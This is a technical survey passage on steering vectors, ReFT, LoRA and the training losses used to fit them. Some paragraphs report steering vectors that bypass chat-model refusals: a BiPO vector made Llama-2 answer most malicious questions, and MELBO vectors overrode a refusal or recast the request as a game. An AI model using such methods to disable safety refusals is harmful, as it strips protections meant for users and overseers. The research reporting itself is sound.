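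These percentages aren't conclusive, because they compare the sizes of two vectors, not how much of fine-tuning's effect each edit could reproduce. The two sites are equivalent for a plain steering vector and differ only when the edit depends on the vector it changes. The paper's appendix gives an extreme case of this difference. If $W_d$ is zero, $y$ is zero for every token, so any function of $y$ is constant, but a function of $x + y$ can still vary with the input, including what attention has just added.

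The later site isn't always better, because once the model has added $x$ and $y$, an edit can't always separate them. Suppose we want to imitate a linear edit $B$ that acts on $y$ alone. Put the values of $x$ and $y$ for many tokens into the columns of $X$ and $Y$. The smallest relative error of any linear edit $A$ on the sum is

$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X+Y) - BY\rVert^2}{\lVert BY\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i,$$

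where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $BY$, each measuring the strength of one pattern across the tokens, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that pattern and the patterns present in $X + Y$. If $x$ and $y$ occupy separate subspaces, the error is zero.

In practice Adila and colleagues train $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ after every layer, with or without the nonlinear function $\phi$, and report average accuracy within a point of full fine-tuning. They also report an advantage over ReFT. Both methods edit after the skip connection, although the blog post attributes the advantage to ReFT editing before it. The 2026 paper itself describes ReFT as acting on the residual stream. The runs also differed in which tokens were edited. The ReFT baseline edited either the last prompt token or seven tokens at each end of the prompt, while Adila and colleagues describe no such selection for their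 own edit. They also dropped the orthonormal rows. They acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the edit site from the effect of editing every layer.

### Where the equivalence fails

A model uses the same weights for every token, so a new bias changes the computation at all 250 tokens of a 50-token prompt and its 200-token response. A ReFT intervention can be limited to selected positions, such as the last prompt token, where it overwrites one hidden state per edited layer. To do the same with a bias, one would have to switch it on for that token and then off again.

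The first-order formulas are less accurate for large edits because they leave out terms that grow with the square of the change. For example, a gated network of width 1 with all weights equal to 1 and $\phi$ as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, maps a positive input $h$ to $h^2$. At $h = 1$, the formula gives a rise in output of 0.2 for an edit of 0.1, while the true rise is 0.21. For an edit of 1, it gives 2 instead of 3. Making the edit ten times as large increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. The bias equality and the DiReFT calculation hold for edits of any size.

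Fine-tuning may also shift hidden states in ways that no linear edit can reproduce. Adila and Cooper computed the exact differences between a fine-tuned model's hidden states and the original's. Adding these differences to the original's hidden states reproduces the fine-tuned model by construction. But when they replaced the differences with the best linear function of the hidden state, the output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or farther. Adila and colleagues later concluded that linear edits are largely sufficient, because edits with and without a nonlinear function scored about equally on one benchmark in Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. These findings can both be true, since two models can be equally accurate without computing the same function.

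**The skip connection.** Even small edits and small weight changes can express different functions. Write the layer's output as $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the feed-forward network's inner vector. Training an output matrix change $\Delta W$ together with a linear edit $A$ gives

$$(I + A)\big(x + (W_2 + \Delta W)F(x)\big).$$

If $A = 0$, only the weights change, and $x$ keeps its coefficient of 1. If $\Delta W = 0$, only the edit is active, and it multiplies $x$ and $W_2F(x)$ by the same matrix. Adila and colleagues prove that training the weights and the edit together can produce almost any linear combination of $x$ and $F(x)$, and that training only one of them cannot.

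They illustrate it with a layer that turns a number $x$ into $(x + \text{ReLU}(x),\ 0)$:

- Changing the output weights gives $(x + \alpha_1\text{ReLU}(x),\ \alpha_2\text{ReLU}(x))$.
- Editing the output gives $(\beta_1(x + \text{ReLU}(x)),\ \beta_2(x + \text{ReLU}(x)))$.
- Doing both can give $(\gamma_1 x + \gamma_2\text{ReLU}(x),\ 0)$.

Suppose the first coordinate should be the absolute value of $x$. For $x = -2$ it should be 2, but ReLU(−2) is 0, so changing the output weights has no effect and the coordinate stays at −2. An edit with $\beta_1 = -1$ corrects this, but it also turns the output for $x = 2$ into −4. Combining the edit with a weight change can produce $-x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is 2 for both inputs.

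The proposition holds $F$ fixed, but full fine-tuning also changes the weights inside $F$. A network with a second inner unit, ReLU(−x), could construct $x$ as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Steering can also get around the restriction in a model with thousands of dimensions, where $x$ and $W_2F(x)$ may point in different directions. An edit can then treat them separately, although Adila and colleagues warn that this would take large coefficients.

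### Training weights and edits together

If the two kinds of change are complementary, training them together should help. In a first attempt, Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an edit side by side, and the combination did barely better than either alone. Their explanation is that both respond to the same errors. Early in training, the gradients of $A$ and $\Delta W$ are approximately

$$E\,(X + W_2F)^\top \quad\text{and}\quad E\,F^\top,$$

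where $E$ holds the current errors, and $X$ and $F$ hold the inputs and inner vectors. Nothing guarantees that the two products have the same main output directions, but in the Llama layers that the researchers measured, those directions nearly coincided.

They therefore force the directions apart. With $V$ as an orthonormal basis for the output directions of LoRA's matrix $B$, they replace the edit's output matrix by

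$$W_2 \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)W_2.$$

The table shows percent accuracy on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence (Winogrande).

| Model | Task | LoRA, rank 8 | Edit | Both | Both, kept orthogonal | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
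| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| | Winogrande | 57.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| | Winogrande | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 37.6 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| | BoolQ | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
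| | Winogrande | 84.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The constraint helps. It beats the unconstrained combination in seven of the nine rows. Constrained training also beats both of its components in six rows, but it brought no gain for Llama on GSM8K or for Gemma and Qwen on Winogrande. (Gemma's Winogrande scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, whatever the method.)

Rank-16 LoRA is a fairer comparison than rank-8 because it trains about as many parameters as the combination does, 0.90% of the model against 0.79%. Constrained training beats it in five rows, ties in one and loses in three. It wins by at most 0.6 points but trails by 5 on Winogrande in Llama, where its standard deviation across runs was 4. The headline improvement of up to 3.8% matches its lead over rank-8 LoRA on BoolQ in Llama, and rank-16 LoRA alone closes nearly all of that gap. The algebra therefore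 supports the claim that the two kinds of change complement each other more strongly than the accuracy results do.

### Two broader accounts

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, go furthest in treating all these methods as one. They describe local weight tuning, LoRA and steering vectors as "dynamic weight updates" with a common form:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + \alpha_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + \alpha_2\,\Delta b).$$

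LoRA sets $\Delta b$ to zero and restricts the rank of $\Delta W$. A steering vector sets $\Delta W$ to zero, so it is equivalent to a change of bias. This equivalence needs no experiment. The empirical claim is that all three methods respond alike as their strength increases.

To test it, the researchers took prompts with two prepared answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They call the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers *preference*, and use the total probability of both answers to measure *utility*, the ability to do the task at all. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the curves had similar shapes for all three methods. Preference rose in a roughly straight line at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined on either side.

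Xu and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that training concentrates hidden states in a small region, or manifold. A large edit, unlike a small one, moves the hidden state far from this region, where later layers can't process it reliably. Curves derived from this idea fit the measurements with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. This is modest support, since the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and many smooth curves would fit equally well. Utility is also an imperfect measure, because a model that writes a good third answer loses utility too.

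The three methods reached similar AxBench scores on Gemma when trained with the ordinary likelihood loss (1.45 for local weight tuning, 1.52 for LoRA and 1.45 for the steering vector). On Qwen the scores differed more, at 1.13, 1.32 and 1.58 respectively. These tests used only ten concepts, and the local weight tuning changed only the matrix that produces the feed-forward output, which is where weight changes and activation edits are most alike.

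Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue instead that steering is a distinct form of adaptation. They define adaptation by its result, as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. Steering fits this definition, and they say it differs from other forms of adaptation because its changes are local and easy to undo. This is consistent with the algebra, because even when a vector equals a bias term, an engineer can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next.

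They draw their evidence from earlier papers and report no new experiments. They rate each family of methods on eight criteria, such as reliability, specificity and the compute it needs, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They list the absence of gradient computation as a practical advantage of steering, which is true of contrastive means but not of ReFT or any other trained intervention. The ratings do reflect this difference, since contrastive methods get a plus for both compute and data efficiency, while optimized ones get a mixed rating on both. Steering also gets a plus for reversibility, but so does LoRA, whose low-rank matrices an engineer can leave out or subtract again.

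## Training objectives: likelihood, preference and reward

The formula of an edit limits what it can do, and the loss determines which edit training produces. Wu and colleagues trained a steering vector at the same layer of the same model with each of three losses, and the AxBench scores were 0.199, 0.663 and 0.756.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens, $p_v(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of $y$ given $x$ when the steering vector $v$ is active, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability without the intervention. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it tends to be lower for longer responses. All the losses also work for LoReFT and LoRA, with $v$ standing for the trainable parameters.

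### Cross-entropy on a target response

The simplest loss takes a response $y^+$ that shows the desired behaviour and makes it more likely:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|} \log p_v\big(y^+_t \mid x,\, y^+_{<t}\big).$$

With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens rather than its own output, so one forward pass with the intervention applied covers the whole response.

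The tokens that the model least expects contribute most to the gradient. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score before the softmax has magnitude $1 - p$, which is 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. In advice on drying herbs that keeps mentioning apple trees, most of the gradient therefore comes from the words about apple trees. The backward pass uses these values to compute a gradient for each edited hidden state, and the gradient for $v$ is the sum of the hidden-state gradients, multiplied by the steering factor.

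The likelihood loss falls whenever the target text becomes more likely, whether or not the change involves the property we care about. Suppose we train a vector to steer output toward apple trees. If the person or model that wrote the targets prefers short sentences, the vector will also steer output toward short sentences.

Subramani and colleagues used cross-entropy loss with a single sentence as the target. In some runs they trained fewer than 768 numbers and expanded them to the full width with a fixed random matrix. *ReFT* and all the trained steering methods in the original AxBench comparison also used cross-entropy, but trained each intervention on many examples.

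### From direct preference optimization to BiPO

A preference pair adds a second response, $y^-$, which answers the same prompt but lacks the property or shows its opposite. A loss that compares the two responses can be insensitive to much of what they share.

The standard loss of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO), which engineers normally use to fine-tune all of a model's weights or a LoRA. It begins with a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose each response has a reward $r(x, y)$, and we want the model $p$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its distance from a reference model $p_0$. With KL divergence as the distance, the best model is

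$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a common model of choice between two options, says that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference between the two rewards, the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. To make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, one then minimizes

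$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The reward has disappeared from the formula, so nobody has to train a separate model to predict it.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, applied this loss to a steering vector, motivated by a weakness of contrastive means. They appended the answer "(A)", which was to keep some buried gold without telling anyone, to a multiple-choice question and had Llama-2 continue the text with the contrastive vector active. The model responded that it could not recommend this. A vector computed from hidden states at the "(A)" token may therefore be a poor guide to the text the model generates next.

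Their method, bi-directional preference optimization or BiPO, draws a sign $d$, either +1 or −1, for each batch of pairs:

$$L_{\text{BiPO}}(v) = -\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \left[\log\frac{p_{dv}(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

With $d = 1$, this objective is DPO, except that training changes only $v$ and the reference is the same model without the vector. With $d = -1$, the model runs with $v$ subtracted, and the minus sign in front of the brackets makes $y^-$ the preferred response. The same vector should therefore produce the behaviour when added and its opposite when subtracted.

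The random sign $d$ has almost no effect when the vector $v$ is small. In that case, the log-probability of a response changes by about $d\,v \cdot g$, where $g$ is its gradient. Putting this into the loss gives $d \times d\,\beta\, v \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$, and since $d \times d$ is always 1, both signs lead to the same update. The sign has an effect only when the vector is large enough that adding and subtracting it no longer change the log-probability by equal and opposite amounts.

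**The anchor.** Write $\Delta$ for the expression in the large brackets. With $d = 1$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\nabla_v\big[\log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_v(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

For each pair, the gradient pushes the vector toward raising the probability of the target relative to the other response. The reference probabilities don't depend on $v$, so they drop out of the part in brackets and affect only the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which changes the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the vector is zero. It shrinks toward zero as the steered model favors the target more strongly than the unsteered model does, so the pair gradually stops affecting the vector.

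### RePS

Wu and colleagues propose reference-free preference steering (RePS) as an alternative to BiPO. They argue that it makes no sense to measure a steered model against the unsteered one when the aim is to produce text that the unsteered model would almost never write.

RePS builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, because the total depends on length. A 60-token response averaging −0.5 per token has a total of −30, while a 30-token response averaging −0.8 has a total of −24. The shorter response has the higher total even though its tokens are less likely on average. SimPO also requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a fixed margin, which RePS leaves out.

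In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used a BiPO-like loss to train a vector to imitate the styles of individual human tutors. At full strength, the vector made replies longer. They attributed this to the loss summing log-probabilities over all tokens, so that long replies could contribute larger margins than short ones.

RePS has a positive branch, with the vector added, and a negative branch. The positive branch computes

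$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^+|}\log p_{fv}(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log p_{fv}(y^- \mid x),$$

where $f$ is a positive steering factor that training draws at random from a fixed list. The weight is

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p_0(y^- \mid x) - \log p_0(y^+ \mid x),\; 1\big).$$

The target gets more weight when it is less likely under the unsteered model. "Reference-free" is therefore not quite accurate, since computing the weight requires running the unsteered model on both responses. But the reference has the opposite role to the one it has in BiPO. In BiPO, improving on the unsteered model is enough to achieve a low loss, whereas here a worse starting point increases the weight on the target.

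The negative branch doesn't subtract the vector. It removes the component of the hidden state along $v$, and only if that component is positive:

$$\Phi_{\text{Null}}(h) = h - \frac{\text{ReLU}(h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Dividing by $\lVert v \rVert^2$ allows for vectors of any length, and the ReLU leaves hidden states with a negative component along $v$ unchanged. This asymmetry suits concepts that have no opposite, such as mentioning apple trees, where the only alternative is not mentioning them. Seeking power does have an opposite, so a vector for it can sensibly be used in both directions.

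With the component removed, the ordinary response should win:

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y^-|}\log p_{\text{Null}}(y^- \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p_{\text{Null}}(y^+ \mid x),$$

$$\beta^- = \max\big(\log p_0(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_0(y^- \mid x),\; 1\big).$$

Since the unsteered model nearly always finds the ordinary response more likely, $\beta^-$ is usually 1. The full loss adds both branches:

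$$L_{\text{RePS}}(v) = -\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-).$$

LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so for them Wu and colleagues use negative steering factors in the negative branch.

### One preference pair through both losses

Suppose a user asks how to dry herbs. The target response mentions apple trees and is 40 tokens long, while the ordinary response doesn't mention them and is 60 tokens long. The log-probabilities below are invented values for a partly trained vector, with per-token averages in brackets.

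| Run | Target response | Ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −120 (−3.0) | −30 (−0.5) |
| Vector added | −80 (−2.0) | −60 (−1.0) |
| Vector subtracted | −150 (−3.75) | −36 (−0.6) |
| Component removed | −128 (−3.2) | −30 (−0.5) |

BiPO with $d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$:

- Adding the vector raised the target by 40 and lowered the ordinary response by 30, so $\Delta = 70$ and $\beta\Delta = 7$.
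- The loss is $-\log\sigma(7) = 0.0009$, down from 0.69 at the start of training.
- The weight on the gradient is also 0.0009, down from 0.5.

With $d = -1$, the target falls by 30 and the ordinary response by 6. The difference is −24, multiplying by $d$ gives 24, and the loss is 0.09.

This pair is almost fully optimized by BiPO's measure, even though the ordinary response's log-probability is still 20 higher than the target's with the vector added. That makes the ordinary response nearly half a billion times as likely.

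RePS with the same numbers:

- The weight is $\beta^+ = -30 + 120 = 90$.
- $\Delta^+ = 90 \times (-2.0) + 1.0 = -179$, for a loss of 179. The gradient has its full weight of 1.
- $\beta^- = 1$ and $\Delta^- = -0.5 + 3.2 = 2.7$, for a loss of 0.07.

On this pair, $\Delta^+$ is far from zero and in practice would never reach it, because the model would have to give each target token a probability of about 99% while the ordinary response stayed at −1.0 per token. RePS weights the log-probability of each target token by $90/40 = 2.25$, compared with $1/60$ for each token of the ordinary response. It therefore comes close to cross-entropy on the target, with a larger weight for more surprising targets. The published formula computes $\beta^+$ from totals. Using per-token averages would reduce $\beta^+$ to 2.5 and make the ordinary response matter more.

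This fits something that Wu and colleagues observed: for the same concept, vectors trained with RePS and with cross-entropy point in similar directions.

### The controlled comparison

Wu and colleagues trained rank-1 steering vectors with all three losses on the AxBench concepts, using 72 preference pairs per concept.

| Loss | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
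|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | not run | not run |
| Cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts, better training data and longer responses, so their scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma-2.

Noise does not explain BiPO's low scores. At layer 10 of the 2B model, BiPO scored below even the contrastive mean, which got 0.297 without training. It did no better when used to train LoRA (0.149) or LoReFT (0.077) instead of a vector.

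RePS's lead over cross-entropy is much less secure. For vectors, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.10. With LoReFT, cross-entropy was slightly ahead at layer 10 (0.768 against 0.758) and further ahead on Gemma-3-12B (0.714 against 0.651). Each configuration ran with one random seed. When the researchers repeated a few runs, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, though an average over 500 concepts should vary less. Every loss got a settings search of the same size, but the researchers had picked the three concepts for the search with the help of RePS-trained vectors. On the 2B model, the search led to 18 epochs in batches of 6 for RePS vectors and 6 epochs in batches of 12 for cross-entropy vectors, so part of the lead may come from the extra updates.

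The vectors do fail differently. At a very high steering factor, a cross-entropy vector for "enjoyable experiences" produced disconnected words and commas, while the RePS vector produced gushing but recognizable phrases about joy. Cross-entropy vectors were also better at detecting a concept in text. Wu and colleagues infer that cross-entropy training produces directions closer to individual words, and RePS training produces directions closer to whole passages. However, the judge's fluency ratings followed similar trends for both.

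The negative branch of RePS might help when the aim is to suppress a concept. To test this, the researchers applied the vectors with negative factors and reversed the concept rating. On Gemma-2, cross-entropy scored slightly higher than RePS in all four settings. On Gemma-3, RePS scored higher, with 1.035 against 0.912 on the 12B model and 1.031 against 0.940 on the 27B model. The negative branch may explain its lead on Gemma-3, but the paper doesn't report suppression scores for RePS without that branch.

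### Does BiPO fail in general?

Wu and colleagues suggest that BiPO fails because training against the reference model favors keeping the target close to its original likelihood, which would rule out drastic changes such as making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. The worked pair points to a slightly different mechanism with the same result. The reference sets the point from which the loss measures progress, rather than pulling the vector back. When the target starts very far behind, the loss becomes small long before the target is likely.

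If that is the problem, lowering $\beta$ would be a simpler remedy than a new loss. With $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, the weight on the worked pair would be 0.33 instead of 0.0009, and the pair would keep influencing training. Wu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues used, and didn't include it in their search.

BiPO worked well in its own paper. Cao and colleagues trained vectors for personas such as power-seeking on Llama-2-7B-chat and had GPT-4 rate the answers to open questions from 1 to 4. The average power-seeking rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. A hallucination vector raised the hallucination rating from 1.37 to 2.64. The persona vectors changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most half a point.

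These behaviours are in some respects easier targets than apple trees, because answers that welcome power and answers that decline it are both on topic, and a chat model might plausibly write either. But one of the paper's experiments targeted text that the model was very unlikely to write. Without steering, Llama-2 answered none of the malicious questions in a test set, but it answered 73% of them with a BiPO vector added. Unlikely targets alone therefore can't explain the failure on AxBench.

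The difference may lie in where the unlikely tokens are. A refusal is largely decided in the first few words, and once a model has begun to comply, the rest of the answer follows fairly naturally. A response that compares every fact about herbs to an orchard is unlikely throughout. A gain of 50 or 70 in log-probability could therefore be enough to get a model to comply but far too little to produce the orchard response. If so, BiPO would fail when the total gap in log-probability is large, rather than whenever the desired behaviour is rare. This is a conjecture, but it could be checked by comparing the gap with the score for each concept.

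At Google DeepMind, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) tested BiPO on much larger models, training vectors for Gemini 1.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On the first version of the model, the vectors raised accuracy by more than 10 points. On the second version, one vector raised it from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 example questions in the prompt gave 95%, and the team ended the project. Wu and colleagues cite this as a sign that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models, but BiPO did improve accuracy, and a simpler method improved it more. The task was also multiple choice, where the unsteered model already gives both answers a reasonable probability, so the result isn't evidence about how well BiPO steers toward unlikely concepts. The team also found that BiPO and plain DPO performed about equally well, as one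 would expect if the random sign hardly matters for small vectors, and recommended DPO because it is simpler.

Lee and colleagues used an anchored loss without the sign. Their preferred responses were real messages from 21 tutors, and the dispreferred ones came from a Llama model fine-tuned on all the tutors together. In the middle part of the dialogues, a judging model rated the steered reply closer to the tutor's style in 58.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Training with an anchored loss therefore also had some effect when the preferred responses were human text, though a modest one.

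Some of BiPO's poor results on AxBench may come from the set-up. Cao and colleagues trained on 307 to 700 examples for most behaviours, about four to ten times the number of pairs that Wu and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues also used a learning rate at least 80 times as high. They trained BiPO at a fixed steering factor of 1 and the vectors for the other two losses at factors from 2 to 20, although they say they chose BiPO's factors to suit it. BiPO clearly works in other settings, but here it failed to insert unrelated concepts when trained on few examples. The anchor is the most likely reason, but the comparison changed too many things at once to prove it.

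### Training on a reward

Cross-entropy and the preference losses all need someone to write the target response in advance. They also judge the vector by how likely it makes that text, which isn't the same as what the steered model writes when left to itself. Reinforcement learning removes both limitations. The steered model writes its own responses, a program or a judge gives each a reward $R$, and training maximizes the average reward

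$$J(v) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_v(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big].$$

One can't differentiate through the choice of a token, and the reward may come from a program that has no gradient. The policy gradient avoids both problems:

$$\nabla_v J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_v(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\; \nabla_v \log p_v(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second factor is the negative gradient of cross-entropy, so the method amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own responses, each weighted by its reward.

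With raw rewards the estimate is very noisy, and if every reward is positive, even poor responses get a push upwards. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, deals with this by comparing responses to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

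If one of four answers to an arithmetic problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The loss is

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(v) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big].$$

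Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current vector divided by its probability under the vector that generated the response. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, which limits how much one batch can change the vector. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from a reference model, and some implementations leave it out. For a steering vector, the reference is again the model with the vector switched off.

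GRPO's strength is that its gradient reinforces whatever made the better responses in a group better. Its main restriction is that the vector learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. (Strictly, the advantage is 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) GRPO can learn from an arithmetic problem that the model gets right one time in four. But if the model never mentions apple trees in advice about herbs, GRPO can't teach it to, because the AxBench score of every response would be zero. Cross-entropy would learn this straight away from a written example. Reward training therefore suits behaviours that the model already shows from time to time, unless training with another loss first produces them. Each step also takes more compute, because the model has to generate text.

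### Matching cached hidden states

A loss doesn't have to use the model's output at all. Suppose we have the hidden states $h^*$ that we would like the model to have at some layer $m$. They could come from the same model with detailed instructions in the prompt, or from a fine-tuned copy. We save them once, then train an edit at layer $l$ to reproduce them:

$$L_{\text{match}}(v) = \sum_i \big\lVert h_i^{(m)}(v) - h_i^* \big\rVert^2,$$

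where $i$ runs over token positions in the training texts and $h_i^{(m)}(v)$ is the hidden state with the vector active.

If $m = l$ and the edit adds $v$ everywhere, then $h_i(v) = h_i + v$, and the best vector has a simple formula:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^* - h_i\big).$$

This is a contrastive mean, so DiffMean is the exact solution to a training problem, but one that ignores everything above the edited layer. If $m$ is a later layer, the formula no longer holds, because the attention and feed-forward networks in between respond nonlinearly to $v$. Finding the vector then requires gradient descent, with a backward pass that starts at layer $m$ instead of at the output.

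This loss weights errors in every coordinate equally, whether or not the coordinate affects what the model writes. A vector can lower the loss substantially by correcting large differences that don't affect the output while missing a small one that determines the next word. This may be why Adila and Cooper's linear fits to the shifts from fine-tuning did no better than ReFT.

### Maximizing change at a later layer

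The last objective has no target of any kind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post whose title gives the method its name, MELBO, looks for vectors of a fixed length that change the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible:

$$\max_{v}\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_t \big\lVert h_{i,t}^{(m)}(v) - h_{i,t}^{(m)}(0)\big\rVert^p\Big)^{1/q} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v \rVert = R.$$

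The outer sum is over prompts, often just one, and the inner sum is over tokens. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the expression is the total squared change. A larger $p$ concentrates the change on a few tokens.

The idea is that networks tend to absorb random disturbances, so a short vector with a large effect on later layers has probably hit a direction that those layers use. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and one can also force each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. If the length $R$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the post's examples, a range of lengths in between gave fluent but different text, whereas random vectors of the same length mostly led to rephrasings. The comparison with random vectors is the author's impression, not a measurement.

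Because training rewards change in any direction, someone has to read the outputs to find out what each vector does. The author trained 32 vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat on one prompt that the model normally refuses. Most produced another refusal in different words. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and others overrode the refusal outright. In a smaller Qwen model without chat training, a vector trained on a single arithmetic problem made the model reason step by step, and accuracy on other problems of the same type rose from 11% to 63%. The loss contained no answers, so the vector can only have brought out an ability that the model already had.

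For small vectors, the maximization can be solved directly, because the change at layer $m$ is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later hidden states with respect to the edited ones. The vector of fixed length that makes $\lVert Jv \rVert$ largest is the top right singular vector of $J$, which standard linear algebra can find without training. An early attempt at a similar shortcut on a small Qwen model found nothing interesting. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) had more success with a version called Power Steering, which came close to MELBO on the model's preference between two answers and used a fraction of the compute. MELBO kept a modest advantage when the model had to generate text, perhaps because a vector strong enough to change what a model writes is too large for the linear approximation. Both methods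 steered more strongly than contrastive means did.

Deep causal transcoding looks for many such vectors at once. As *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes it, the method fits a small network to the map from an edit $\theta$ at the early layer to the change that it causes at the later one:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\big(e^{\langle v_k,\, \theta\rangle} - 1\big)\,u_k.$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction at the early layer, $u_k$ is the change it produces at a later layer, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of the connection. After fitting, the $v_k$ serve as steering vectors. The exponential makes the effect grow faster than the edit, and it worked better than a linear or quadratic function.

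## Compute and memory of a training step

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the trained numbers. Updating a steering vector takes almost no compute because it has only a few thousand numbers. The two passes run through most or all of the frozen model and account for nearly all the compute.

### Operations per token

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer multiplies vectors by weight matrices. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations per token. For Llama-3 8B, which has 8.03 billion weights, that is about 16 billion operations.

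The backward pass can involve two more products at each matrix. If $y = Wx$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, these are

$$\nabla_x = W^\top g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_W = g\,x^\top.$$

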